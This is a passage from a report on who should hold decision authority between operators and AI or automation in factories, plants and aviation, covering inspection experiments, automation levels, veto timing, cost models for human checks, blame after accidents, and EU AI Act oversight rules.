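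The AI was about 85 percent accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook lit button icons for defects. Ünal and colleagues consider this acceptable because the operator checks everything the AI flags. Those checks catch false alarms but not defects the AI misses, and operators looked at the product 82 percent less often with the AI. Some of the fall in mental demand may therefore come from checking less. The paper does not report how many defects got through or how many operators answered the questionnaires. In interviews, several operators said they felt less involved and were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI.

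Passalacqua and colleagues, from the business school HEC Montréal and its partners, studied what happens to this involvement when the AI is removed. They had 102 undergraduates inspect and finish snowshoes at a training factory, where six of every 30 snowshoes had errors. One group worked without AI, a second had AI that made the decision and was always right, and a third had AI that only suggested a decision and missed one error in six. The third group felt more autonomy than the second. When the researchers then removed the AI, the second group was worse at judging the snowshoes than the third (p = 0.022).

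Passalacqua and colleagues conclude that trainees should keep the decision. They may be right, but the AI that made suggestions was also less reliable, and participants knew it, which gave them a reason to check the snowshoes for themselves. The experiment cannot separate the effect of keeping the decision from the effect of knowing the AI was less reliable. The statistics imply that only about 31 of the 102 participants were in the final comparison.

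Couture (2024), in *L'impact des contre-mesures cognitives sur l'engagement et la résilience des opérateurs manufacturiers*, a thesis from HEC Montréal, used the same kind of task with students and teachers. In the comparison group, accuracy fell from 99.1 to 90.6 percent after the always-correct AI was removed. The drop is larger than it looks, because approving every snowshoe would score 80 percent. The time per snowshoe rose from 27 to 34 seconds, so participants would have kept up with a 30-second production cycle only while they had the AI.

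Three other groups had extra help while the AI was working. One saw arrows projected next to the defect, one saw a coloured display of how engaged they seemed from their breathing and movement, and one had both. Their accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. But these aids did not significantly change self-reported engagement or motivation, so it is unclear why they would help. The comparison group was only 11 people from an earlier experiment, possibly the one by Passalacqua and colleagues. The evidence for the slowdown is stronger, because all four groups needed three to seven seconds longer per snowshoe. A factory that sets its cycle time by how fast people work with AI should plan to slow the line when the AI fails.

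In both snowshoe experiments, the researchers removed the AI openly, so the drop in accuracy does not show how people would cope with an AI that keeps running and misses defects.

### Who sets the pace

A well-known account of stress at work, the job demand-control model of the sociologist Robert Karasek, holds that high demands are most harmful when people have little say over how they meet them. It distinguishes four kinds of job, shown here with production-line examples:

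| | Much say over the work | Little say over the work |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | Active: solving faults on a fast line, with the right to slow it | High strain: keeping up with a pace that software sets |
| Low demands | Low strain: inspecting at one's own speed | Passive: confirming the AI's verdicts |

In *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, Van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023) tested pace and control with 20 people, 14 of whom had jobs. Each person had 90 seconds to fill each board with coloured tiles alongside a robot. Sometimes the person chose the order of the tiles and the robot followed. At other times the robot led, at a fast or a slow pace.

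When people led, they rated all five workload measures, including time pressure and frustration, lower than when the fast robot led. They also placed tiles slightly faster (6.8 seconds each, compared with 7.5), so the lower ratings did not come from working more slowly. Slowing the robot reduced only mental demand and time pressure. Having control seems to have helped more than a slower pace. However, people who followed the robot had less control and also had the extra work of watching which tile it chose.

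The experiment supports the idea that both demands and control matter. It does not test whether combining high demands with low control is especially harmful, because that would need a fourth condition, with the person leading at a slower pace. It also cannot show an effect on errors, because a tile fitted only when placed correctly.

*Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 studies of robots that work beside people and reports less stress when people could adjust the robot's speed. This also fits Karasek's account. But the studies identified only 61 of their 1,031 participants as workers, and all but two took place in laboratories, where participants didn't risk losing their jobs for being slow.

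Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2024), in *Lucy and the chocolate factory*, found that Amazon warehouses with robots had 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain. They attribute at least part of the increase to the faster pace. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that workers at these sites described the job in online posts as less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast. Some reported burnout, and others "zoned out".

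Amazon reports that its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time incidents in 2022. The lost-time figure is consistent with the study, which defines severe injuries as those that keep people off work. The recordable figure is harder to reconcile with the study because it normally includes many less severe injuries. Both figures cover only one year, and a simple comparison of sites does not adjust for other differences between them.

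The warehouse results show that a faster pace can do harm, but they concern injuries, not stress, and the researchers did not measure how much say the workers had. The robots also moved goods instead of giving advice. Each half of Karasek's account therefore has some support, but there is no good test of the two combined when AI sets the pace. Such a test would be useful because some AI advice is meant to make operators faster. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024) describes a factory whose managers noticed that some operators worked much faster than others. The researchers trained a model on past data to recommend how operators could speed up. Such advice may make the work easier if operators can ignore it, but if managers turn the predicted speed into a target, demands rise and control falls.

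A site can give operators more control without slowing the line on average. With a small stock of units on either side of a station, an operator can spend 50 seconds on a doubtful part and catch up on the next few.

### The stop cord

In Toyota's production system, an assembly worker who notices a problem can pull a cord beside the line to call a team leader. If they fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work area, the line keeps moving. Otherwise it stops. The cord gives decision authority to someone with little formal rank, and a worker who has ten seconds to judge a part can pull it to get more time. The worker may still be punished for a mistaken pull, depending on how the team leader and managers react.

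AI can make it harder for an operator to justify stopping the line. Suppose the AI passes a part, but the operator sees what might be a crack. A needless stop that would look like caution without AI becomes a recorded disagreement with a system that is nearly always right.

The record can also mislead managers about whether stopping was worthwhile. On a line with a 30-second cycle, a two-minute stop loses four units, or $200 if each unit brings in $50 of profit. If a cracked part that reaches a customer costs $2,000, stopping saves money whenever the chance of a real crack is above 10 percent. An operator who is right in one stop out of five saves the company money, because five stops cost $1,000 and prevent a $2,000 loss. But the log shows that the AI was right four times out of five, and a manager who looks only at that figure will tell the operator to stop less often.

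A production target adds to this pressure. Units lost to a stop appear in that day's figures, while the crack may not show up for months, and then in another department's budget. If the target makes no allowance for stops, each one counts against the operator.

Managers can reduce both pressures by subtracting stopped time from the target and by having the team leader examine the part before seeing the AI's verdict. Operators should be able to stop the line for danger without anyone's agreement, and machinery law generally requires an emergency stop.

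None of the factory studies tested whether operators would stop a line against the AI's advice. A site could test this by sending through harmless defective units that the AI is set to pass, once on an ordinary shift and once when the line is behind target. If operators pull the stop cord much less often when the line is behind, pressure to meet the target has, in practice, taken away much of their authority to stop the line.

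## Deciding who has the final say

A production target can take away an operator's authority in practice, and so can software that acts before the operator has finished checking. A site that introduces AI suggestions therefore has to decide what happens when the operator and the software disagree, and when the operator has not yet answered.

### Levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale for how much a computer does and how much it leaves to a person. The table paraphrases a simplified version from Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) and adds a last column showing who has the final say.

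| Level | What the computer does | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Operator |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Operator |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Operator |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Operator |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the operator approves | Operator |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a set time | Depends on the time |
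| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | Machine |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | Machine |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its own rules call for it | Machine |
| 10 | Decides and acts without the operator | Machine |

Most real choices are among four arrangements: the operator must approve each action (level 5), the machine acts unless the operator vetoes it (level 6), the machine acts and then reports (level 7), or authority shifts with the situation, for example from level 5 in normal operation to level 7 in an emergency. Levels 8 and 9 are rarely suitable for a control room, because an operator who does not know that a valve has moved may misread the next fault.

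*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation, so a single number can't describe a whole system. Software for the methanol tank might gather and analyse readings with no human help, recommend the backup nitrogen supply, and leave the operator to press the button. Inagaki reports that a committee of the US National Research Council made a similar distinction for air traffic control. The committee favoured high automation for gathering and analysing information but wanted human controllers to make most of the decisions.

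The scale describes who may do what but doesn't predict how well that arrangement will work. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the researcher David Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors Review of AI-Based Autonomous Operation in Nuclear Power Plants*, compare two scales from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, whose levels do not correspond exactly. The older scale includes "operation by exception", in which the plant largely runs itself but operators must approve critical decisions. Han and Kim pair this with a level on the newer AI scale at which algorithms make decisions under human oversight, but the description of that level does not require anyone to approve anything. A site should therefore write down which actions need approval and not rely on the name of a level.

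### A veto needs enough time

The usefulness of a right of veto depends on how much time operators have to check the proposed action. Suppose they need 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and those who finish checking stop 80 percent of wrong actions.

| Time allowed for a veto | Operators who finish checking | Wrong actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2% | 2% |
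| 40 seconds | 50% | 40% |
| 60 seconds | 98% | 78% |

An operator who has only 20 seconds to veto an action formally holds decision authority, but in practice the machine has it. The operator could veto every action without reading it, but that would also stop the right ones. A longer veto period helps only if the plant can wait, since the action has to start within the response window.

Operators can formally have the final say but little time to use it. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system tells pilots to climb, for example, they should start climbing within five seconds. Inagaki places the system at level 4 because it cannot move the aircraft and pilots may disregard the instruction if they are definitely sure it is wrong. Few pilots could become sure of that in five seconds unless they already had the other aircraft in sight.

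Approval and veto differ in practice when the operator doesn't respond. If the methanol tank loses its nitrogen while the operator is busy elsewhere, a system that needs approval lets the tank collapse, while one that acts unless vetoed switches to the backup, perhaps needlessly. For each action, the site should choose the default that does less harm. Switching to backup nitrogen unnecessarily does little harm, but shutting down a whole unit unnecessarily may do a great deal.

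Inagaki also describes a computer simulation, at levels 5, 6 and 7, of the nuclear emergency procedure for a burst steam generator tube. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time and level 7 the lowest workload. The simulation used a model of the operators' tasks in place of real operators, so it can't show whether people would have used their veto well.

### The case for the operator

The classic argument for human authority comes from aviation. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, starts from the rule that "the human operator must be in command". Pilots bear ultimate responsibility for a flight, and American regulations give them almost unlimited authority to fulfil it. Billings adds that both aircraft and automation fail in ways that designers did not foresee, and that people are good at detecting signals in noise, reasoning under uncertainty and drawing on analogies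 when a situation is new to them.

One of Billings's examples is the United Airlines DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City in 1989. An engine had broken up and disabled the hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. No procedure covered this, but the crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. A plant operator may also know things that no sensor records, for example that a maintenance crew is standing next to the pump the software recommends starting.

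Billings adds that people are in command only if they are involved and informed and can monitor the automation, which must behave predictably. People and machines must also each have information about what the other is trying to do. An operator who only presses "accept" on a diagnosis that nobody can check in time does not meet these conditions, even if the site's rules give that operator the final say.

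The American aviation regulator, the FAA, adopted the principle in a design standard, *Automation*, which requires automated systems to keep the user in command because the user is responsible and automation can fail.

The argument from responsibility is the weaker of these two reasons. It assumes that the responsible person can act, but someone with authority may not have time to use it. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, warn against blaming a person who had almost no time to act merely because they had full authority. Billings also concedes that designers must automate tasks too time-critical for people to perform effectively.

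Billings's claim that computers could learn from experience and respond to new situations only in narrow, well-understood domains is now dated. Current language models can propose responses to faults that nobody programmed them to handle, as they did in the simulated acetone plant. But the point about unforeseen failures applies even more to these models than to the autopilots of 1991, because engineers find it much harder to predict when a language model will be wrong.

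### The case for the machine when time is short

Inagaki's main example is an aircraft that loses an engine during take-off. The pilot should normally abort if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and should take off and come back to land if it is above that speed. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and begin to brake. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

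The model compares the expected loss under each arrangement, given that an alert has sounded. In outline:

expected loss = Σ P(situation | alert) × P(response | situation) × cost

The sum covers every combination of situation and response. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the answer can change with speed. Suppose 10 percent of alerts are false, the machine aborts on every alert, and the pilot recognises every false alert but aborts too late on 5 percent of the real ones.

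| | Well below V1 | Just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless abort | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of a late abort | 1 | 100 |
| Expected loss if the machine decides | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Expected loss if the pilot decides | 0.045 | 4.5 |

The pilot is equally skilled in both columns, but authority moves to the machine because a late abort near V1 can send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

Inagaki's full analysis shows the same pattern. The pilot should decide at speeds well below V1, the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate, and in between, the choice depends on the circumstances. Inagaki describes this as a proof that neither side should always have authority. The proof is about the model, and applying it to a plant requires estimates of how likely operators are to hesitate, how likely alerts are to be false, and how serious the consequences of errors would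 be. Few plants have these estimates.

Inagaki, Takae and Moray found in 1999 that improving the cockpit display alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority to the machine did. Cockpits show "engine failure", which the pilot has to translate into "stop" or "go" depending on the speed. The improved display gave the answer directly. Under the model, this would let pilots keep authority throughout.

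Machines can also act to complete what a person is trying to do. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a terrain warning but left the speed brakes extended, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically would have prevented the crash, and that hardly anyone would want full thrust with the speed brakes extended.

Inagaki and Sheridan make a more general case using a driver who fails to brake. The computer can either warn the driver or brake by itself:

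P(warning prevents accident) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

P(automatic action prevents accident) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

People do not always respond to warnings, so automatic action prevents at least as many accidents as warnings do, even when the computer sometimes misses a danger. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machine authority is indispensable. They acknowledge that needless braking is worse than a needless warning, but their conclusion depends on how often each occurs.

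Suppose software assesses a plant 1,000 times and only one of those situations is dangerous. It detects 99 percent of dangers, raises a false alarm in 1 percent of safe situations, and always detects when the operator has not acted. Operators respond to 80 percent of correct warnings and ignore the false ones. Automatic action then prevents about 0.2 more accidents than warnings do, but causes ten needless interventions. It is worth having only if an accident does more than about 50 times as much harm as a needless intervention. Switching to a backup supply to protect a tank that could collapse easily meets that condition, but shutting down a refinery unit may not.

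People's willingness to accept a machine's authority depends on what the machine does with it. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were reluctant to let the computer block a lane change. The computer never made a mistake in these experiments, so resistance could be stronger in real use. Operators might similarly accept software that starts a pump they forgot but object to software that blocks their command. For the lane change, Inagaki and Sheridan suggest a compromise in which the steering wheel stiffens but still turns if the driver pushes harder. A control room could require a second, deliberate confirmation for any command the software flags as dangerous.

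Whether an operator can respond in time also depends partly on how the system is designed. If the software can detect a fault early enough to take over, it can often warn the operator at the same moment. Before concluding that the software has to decide, site managers should check whether earlier detection or a simple holding action would give the operator enough time.

### Verified shutdown systems and learned systems

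Industrial plants already let safety systems override people. Some people argue that this is acceptable because these systems are simple and engineers can verify them, and that software that learned its behaviour from data should not have the same power.

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) supports much of this for nuclear plants. Engineers there make emergency shutdown reliable with diverse equipment, analogue backup and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. Bye, who works for the Halden project in Norway, thinks this area is not ready for AI. AI developers may be pleased with 94 percent accuracy, but nuclear control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

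It is hard to show by testing alone that a system is extremely reliable. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, engineers would need about three million independent tests with no failures. For a simple shutdown circuit, they can avoid this by inspecting the logic and proving that it is correct, but they cannot yet do so for a large language model.

Bye is more open to learned controllers for routine tasks. One such controller, presented at an NRC conference in 2024, regulated a tank level in the chemical industry that a conventional controller could not. Bye reports that it worked perfectly once trained. Engineers can limit such a controller to a few inputs and outputs, test it for that one use, and rely on the separate safety system if it fails. The claim that the plant is safe then depends on the conventional equipment.

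This arrangement is sound only if the controller does not trigger the safety system too often. Suppose a shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands. If the plant needs it once in ten years, the expected accident rate is one in 10,000 years. A learned controller that pushes the plant to its shutdown limits once a year raises that rate to one in 1,000 years, even with the same safety system. A good controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as the cooling-water controller did for the dirty condenser.

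The strongest objection to this position is that "learned" is a crude criterion. A small network with fixed weights and a bounded output may be easier to verify than thousands of pages of hand-written code. Bye notes that engineers can to some extent treat machine-learning algorithms as deterministic software, because they can check that the same input gives the same output. This consistency doesn't show that the output is correct, but it makes testing meaningful. A better rule would judge any system by what engineers can demonstrate about it and by the worst thing it can do. At present, that rule would still bar language models from overriding an operator in a safety function.

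Shutting down is not always safe either. A reactor still needs cooling after it stops, and disconnecting a power line can overload nearby lines. In those cases, even a simple automatic action needs a careful analysis of its consequences.

### Shifting authority by agreed rules

If the right decision-maker depends on the situation, authority could move between operator and machine during a shift. Inagaki describes several triggers for this change: a defined event (such as a pressure passing a limit), a measurement of the operator's workload, or a computer model's prediction of overload. In the US Navy's Aegis combat system, one mode leaves everything to the operator, another automates the preparation but requires a person to press the fire button, and a third fires without human action because a person may not have time to respond.

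The engineer William Rouse argued in 1988 that people need help most when they are least able to ask for it. The laboratory evidence that Inagaki reviews is mixed on whether the person or the computer should decide when to hand over a task. In one experiment, people managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to hand over another task. In a different experiment, letting the computer choose seemed better when workload rose suddenly. Tired people were less likely to switch on the automation even when they were supposed to.

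Triggers based on workload look premature for industry. Of the classifications of nuclear operators' workload described earlier, the best was right about 72 percent of the time, so a system that relied on it would often take control from an operator who was coping or leave it with one who was not. A trigger based on a defined event is cruder, but operators can learn it and engineers can test it.

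Shifting authority creates a distinct kind of accident. At Nagoya in 1994, an Airbus pilot accidentally put the autopilot into go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilot wanted to land and pushed the nose down without cancelling the mode. The autopilot corrected for this as a disturbance, pushing harder the other way, and the aircraft crashed. In another crash, near Strasbourg, the crew intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that produced a descent of 3,300 feet a minute.

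Frequent mode changes make such confusion more likely. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. Inagaki and Moray (1999) found that people trusted automation that could take authority under time pressure more when it was more reliable. Even people whose trust matches a system's reliability can be wrong about which mode it is in.

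A plant can limit these problems by assigning authority for each action separately. For the methanol tank, the software could be allowed to reduce pump power and start the backup supply whenever nitrogen stops flowing, while the operator decides everything else, including whether to halt production. The screen should always show whether the software or the operator controls each piece of equipment. After an automatic action, control should return to the operator only when they confirm taking it, so that they are never in control of a valve without knowing it.

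### When a human check helps

A site can use the catch rate and the false rejection rate to compare two arrangements: the machine carries out every suggestion, or an operator checks each one first. Let q be the share of suggestions that are wrong, C the catch rate and F the false rejection rate. If all errors cost the same and delay costs nothing, the check helps when:

q × C > (1 − q) × F

The left side is the share of all suggestions that the operator corrects, and the right side is the share where the operator replaces a right suggestion with a wrong action, assuming that every rejection of a right suggestion has this result. If operators often find another good action, F should count only the rejections that lead to a wrong one.

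Suppose 5 percent of the AI's suggestions are wrong and operators reject 3 percent of the right ones. If they catch 40 percent of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 suggestions they correct 20 and wrongly reject an average of 28.5, so their check does harm. If they catch 80 percent, they correct 40 and the check helps. The break-even catch rate is 57 percent.

Errors rarely cost the same, and checking takes time. With costs and delay, the condition becomes:

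q × C × H > (1 − q) × F × K + D

H is the loss from carrying out a wrong suggestion, K is the loss from rejecting a right one, and D is the average loss from delay per suggestion. The rows below use the same rates of 5 percent wrong advice and 3 percent false rejections.

| Case | Gain from catches | Loss from false rejections | Loss from delay | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% catch rate, H = K = 1 | 0.020 | 0.0285 | 0 | Harm |
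| 80% catch rate, H = K = 1 | 0.040 | 0.0285 | 0 | Benefit |
| 40% catch rate, H = 10, K = 1 | 0.200 | 0.0285 | 0 | Benefit |
| The same, but checking makes 2% of actions too late, at a cost of 10 each | 0.200 | 0.0285 | 0.200 | Harm |
| 80% catch rate, H = 1, K = 3 | 0.040 | 0.0855 | 0 | Harm |

A mediocre check is worthwhile when wrong actions are very harmful, but a small delay can cancel the benefit. The last row applies to advice to shut down, where refusing good advice may be far worse than following bad advice.

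The Siemens circuit-board experiment shows that who should have the final say can depend on the display. If all errors are weighted equally, having workers check the AI made results worse when they saw only its score, but better when they also saw a heatmap.

Better software makes the human check harder to justify on these terms. Suppose only 1 percent of suggestions are wrong and operators still reject 3 percent of the right ones. Even if they caught every error, they would correctly reject 1 percent of all suggestions and wrongly reject 2.97 percent. To justify the check, they would have to reject far fewer correct suggestions.

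Small trials will often not settle the question. In the earlier example of four catches in ten, the confidence interval includes the break-even point of 57 percent. The site could still decide if the costs were very unequal.

The formula also leaves out considerations that can reverse the answer, such as rare disasters. Suppose one suggestion in 10,000 would cause a disaster with a loss of 100,000 units. That adds an average loss of ten units per suggestion, far more than anything in the table. A trial with 100 wrong suggestions probably won't include such a case, so the result depends on whether operators would catch a kind of error they have never been tested on.

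The formula also ignores that operators and software can be wrong for the same reason. A sensor that misleads the software may mislead the operator too, so a catch rate measured on errors visible on the screen overstates the protection operators provide. Checking also gives operators practice they may need when the software fails, and the formula leaves this out.

Finally, a cost comparison leaves out legitimacy. People who work in a plant or live near it may reasonably want a person to decide whether to vent gas over a town, even if a machine would make slightly fewer errors on average. The comparison can estimate the losses from the extra errors, but it can't show that people are wrong to hold that preference.

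### Practice in 2026

Grid, rail and air traffic organisations are keeping people in charge while they study higher automation. AI4REALNET, a European research project, covers all three fields. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* sets out the project's three levels: full human control, people and AI learning together, and full control by trustworthy AI. By September 2025 the partners had demonstrated their framework in simulated environments and defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Those tests can show how an AI agent copes with simulated failures and cyberattacks, but they give no experience of handing it a live network.

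*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes how a dispatcher managing congested power lines receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and the AI's confidence, then accepts it, asks for more information or looks for another action. This is level 4 on Sheridan's scale. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, written partly by staff of the Dutch and French grid operators and the Swiss railways, reports that people still bear ultimate responsibility for safety in air traffic management. It also cites a proposal for grid assistants that would alert the operator in advance when the assistant's confidence is low, giving the operator time to take over.

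Some chemical plants have gone further and given AI control of narrow tasks. In 2022, a controller that had learned by trial and error, supplied by Yokogawa, ran the valves of a distillation column in Japan for 35 days. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, adopted it permanently in 2023. The controller adjusts the valves continuously, so the operator supervises the process and does not approve each move. It resembles the confined controllers that Bye would accept, and its task is much narrower than diagnosing any fault and choosing the response.

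The pilot at Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, comes closer to that. Borouge announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept with Honeywell at its Ruwais site, after trials in 2025. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* reports that the proof of concept took place in live production and indicated that the technology could raise efficiency by up to 20 percent and cut downtime by 20 percent. These figures are estimates, not measured results. In June, Honeywell reported that Borouge would do more work to demonstrate autonomous operations and assess whether to extend them to other facilities.

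Honeywell's own account of the pilot, *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026), makes the bolder claim that an AI agent identified and corrected abnormal situations by itself "with minimal operator oversight". Ford calls for explicit rules on what AI may recommend, what it may carry out, and when people or existing automation take precedence. This is sensible, but the article does not give the rules that applied at Ruwais. It also does not report how many situations the agent handled, how many of its actions were wrong, or how long an operator had to stop an action.

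Warning times vary between accounts. Honeywell's earlier figure for its software at the Port Arthur refinery was an average of 12 minutes before the alarm, while Ford gives up to ten. Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward “autonomous control rooms” with Borouge Pilot* (2026) reports five to ten minutes from early pilots of the product shown at Ruwais. Honeywell planned to sell that product from the third quarter of 2026. An operator who needs six minutes to check a diagnosis could use a veto with ten minutes' warning but not with five. Before deciding which actions the machine may take without approval, a buyer should ask for the full distribution of warning times, including the events the software missed.

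## Who answers for the outcome

After an accident, investigators ask who made the decision, and the obvious answer is the person who had the final say on paper. If an operator needs six minutes to check a diagnosis and has only five, they may have to answer for an action they had no real chance to change. The software's log will record to the second when they pressed "accept". Operators may well blame themselves too, since the cadets in the drone experiment felt almost as responsible with AI advice as without it.

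### How blame reaches the operator

Designers, suppliers, managers and operators all have some control over an automated system, but after an accident people tend to blame whoever acted last. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology.

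One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and it fell into the Atlantic. Public discussion focused much more on their mistakes than on the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand at cruising altitude and then returned control to them in difficult conditions. Elish's handful of cases shows that blame can be misplaced in this way, but not how often this happens.

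David Woods, who studies how people work with machines, and the anaesthetist Richard Cook were more interested in what happens before the accident. *Behind Human Error*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes a double bind in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to do what they think is needed. Woods had seen something similar in a 1987 experiment with Emilie Roth and Kevin Bennett. Technicians used an early AI system to look for faults in a device. The system prompted them for readings and gave instructions for the next step. Situations its designers had not foreseen kept arising, and the technicians needed their own understanding of the device to redirect the system.

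A manager can criticise operators for following a wrong suggestion or for rejecting a right one, but when they follow a wrong one, part of the blame falls on the software. This also gives operators a reason to accept suggestions without thinking them through.

### Longford

On 25 September 1998, a heat exchanger broke apart at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia. The explosion and fire killed two workers, injured eight and cut off gas to most of the state of Victoria for more than two weeks. A flow of warm oil had stopped about four hours earlier, leaving the steel so cold that it became brittle. The steel cracked when workers restored the flow.

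Esso told the royal commission into the accident that its operators had been trained to know about this danger, and it blamed one of the control-room operators on duty. The commission cleared him in 1999, finding that the people running the plant did not know what the loss of warm oil could do and that Esso had failed to teach them. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who gave evidence to the commission, adds in *Lessons from Longford* (2000) that Esso had moved its engineers from the site to Melbourne and that operators had grown used to hundreds of alarms a day. A court later fined Esso A$2 million.

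The Longford operators had hours to act and nobody stopped them, but they lacked knowledge, so a rule that only guaranteed them enough time would not have helped. Blame moved from the operator to the company only because a public inquiry had the power to demand documents. Most industrial accidents are investigated internally, by the organisation with the most to gain from a finding of operator error.

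### The case for naming someone

A serious counterargument comes from Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built up the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. He held that if you can't point to the person responsible when something goes wrong, nobody was ever really responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996) that when many people contribute to a software system, each can blame someone else, and all of them can blame the computer. A person who knows they will have to explain a failure has a reason to ask awkward questions before it happens.

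This is a good argument for naming someone, but it does not have to be the operator. The argument works only if the named person can act on those awkward questions, by delaying an installation, paying for another sensor or slowing the line. An operator on a night shift can do none of these. Since 2016, UK rules have made individual senior managers at banks answerable for specific parts of the business. For AI suggestions, the equivalent would be the manager who approved the tool, the staffing and the time limits. Operators would still answer for what they could control, such as ignoring a clear reading when they had ten minutes to look at it.

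### The rules in December 2026

The laws and guidance that apply to AI suggestions mostly describe what a person must be able to do, but rarely address whether the person has time to do it.

| Rules | Who must be able to do what | Status | Test of available time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system, and their employer must give them the authority | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
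| EU Machinery Regulation | Workers must be able to stop a dangerous machine | Applies from 20 January 2027 | None for checking a decision |
| US grid reliability standards | Certified operators must be able to act, or order others to act, to protect the grid | In force | Only for plans to disconnect customers |
| US nuclear rules | Only licensed operators may handle a reactor's controls | In force, under revision | Yes, for manual actions that the safety case relies on |
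| Multinational guidance on AI in operational technology (2025) | People should stay in charge of safety and be able to run the plant without the AI | Voluntary | None |

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under *Article 14*, those people must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any situation, and stop the system in a safe state.

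The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk, keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and inform workers before it starts using the system. A company that requires a supervisor's password for every override would have trouble showing that its operators have the necessary authority.

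These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. A system already in use by the relevant date stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private grid company that installs a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties, and would have a reason to describe every software update as minor, since a significant design change would bring the tool under the rules.

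Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the Act, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. The one duty that already applies only requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, not to guarantee any particular level of it.

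### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and chemical plants are not on that list. AI at the simulated acetone plant would count as high-risk only if it qualified another way, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment.

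The 2026 amendment narrowed "safety component" to mean a part that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or quality control does not count. Since the provider defines the intended purpose, a supplier could try to avoid the rules by calling its product an assistant. The European Union partly prevented this by still counting a system if its failure would endanger health and safety.

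The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk AI in May 2026. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, they add the condition that a system is high-risk only if a government has designated the company using it as a critical entity. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one grid company but not at its neighbour. AI that monitors grid stability by looking for anomalies in grid data counts as high-risk, but AI that forecasts demand to optimise the grid does not if other systems handle the core safety functions. A maintenance tool for gas pipelines is also not high-risk if the existing safety systems keep working independently.

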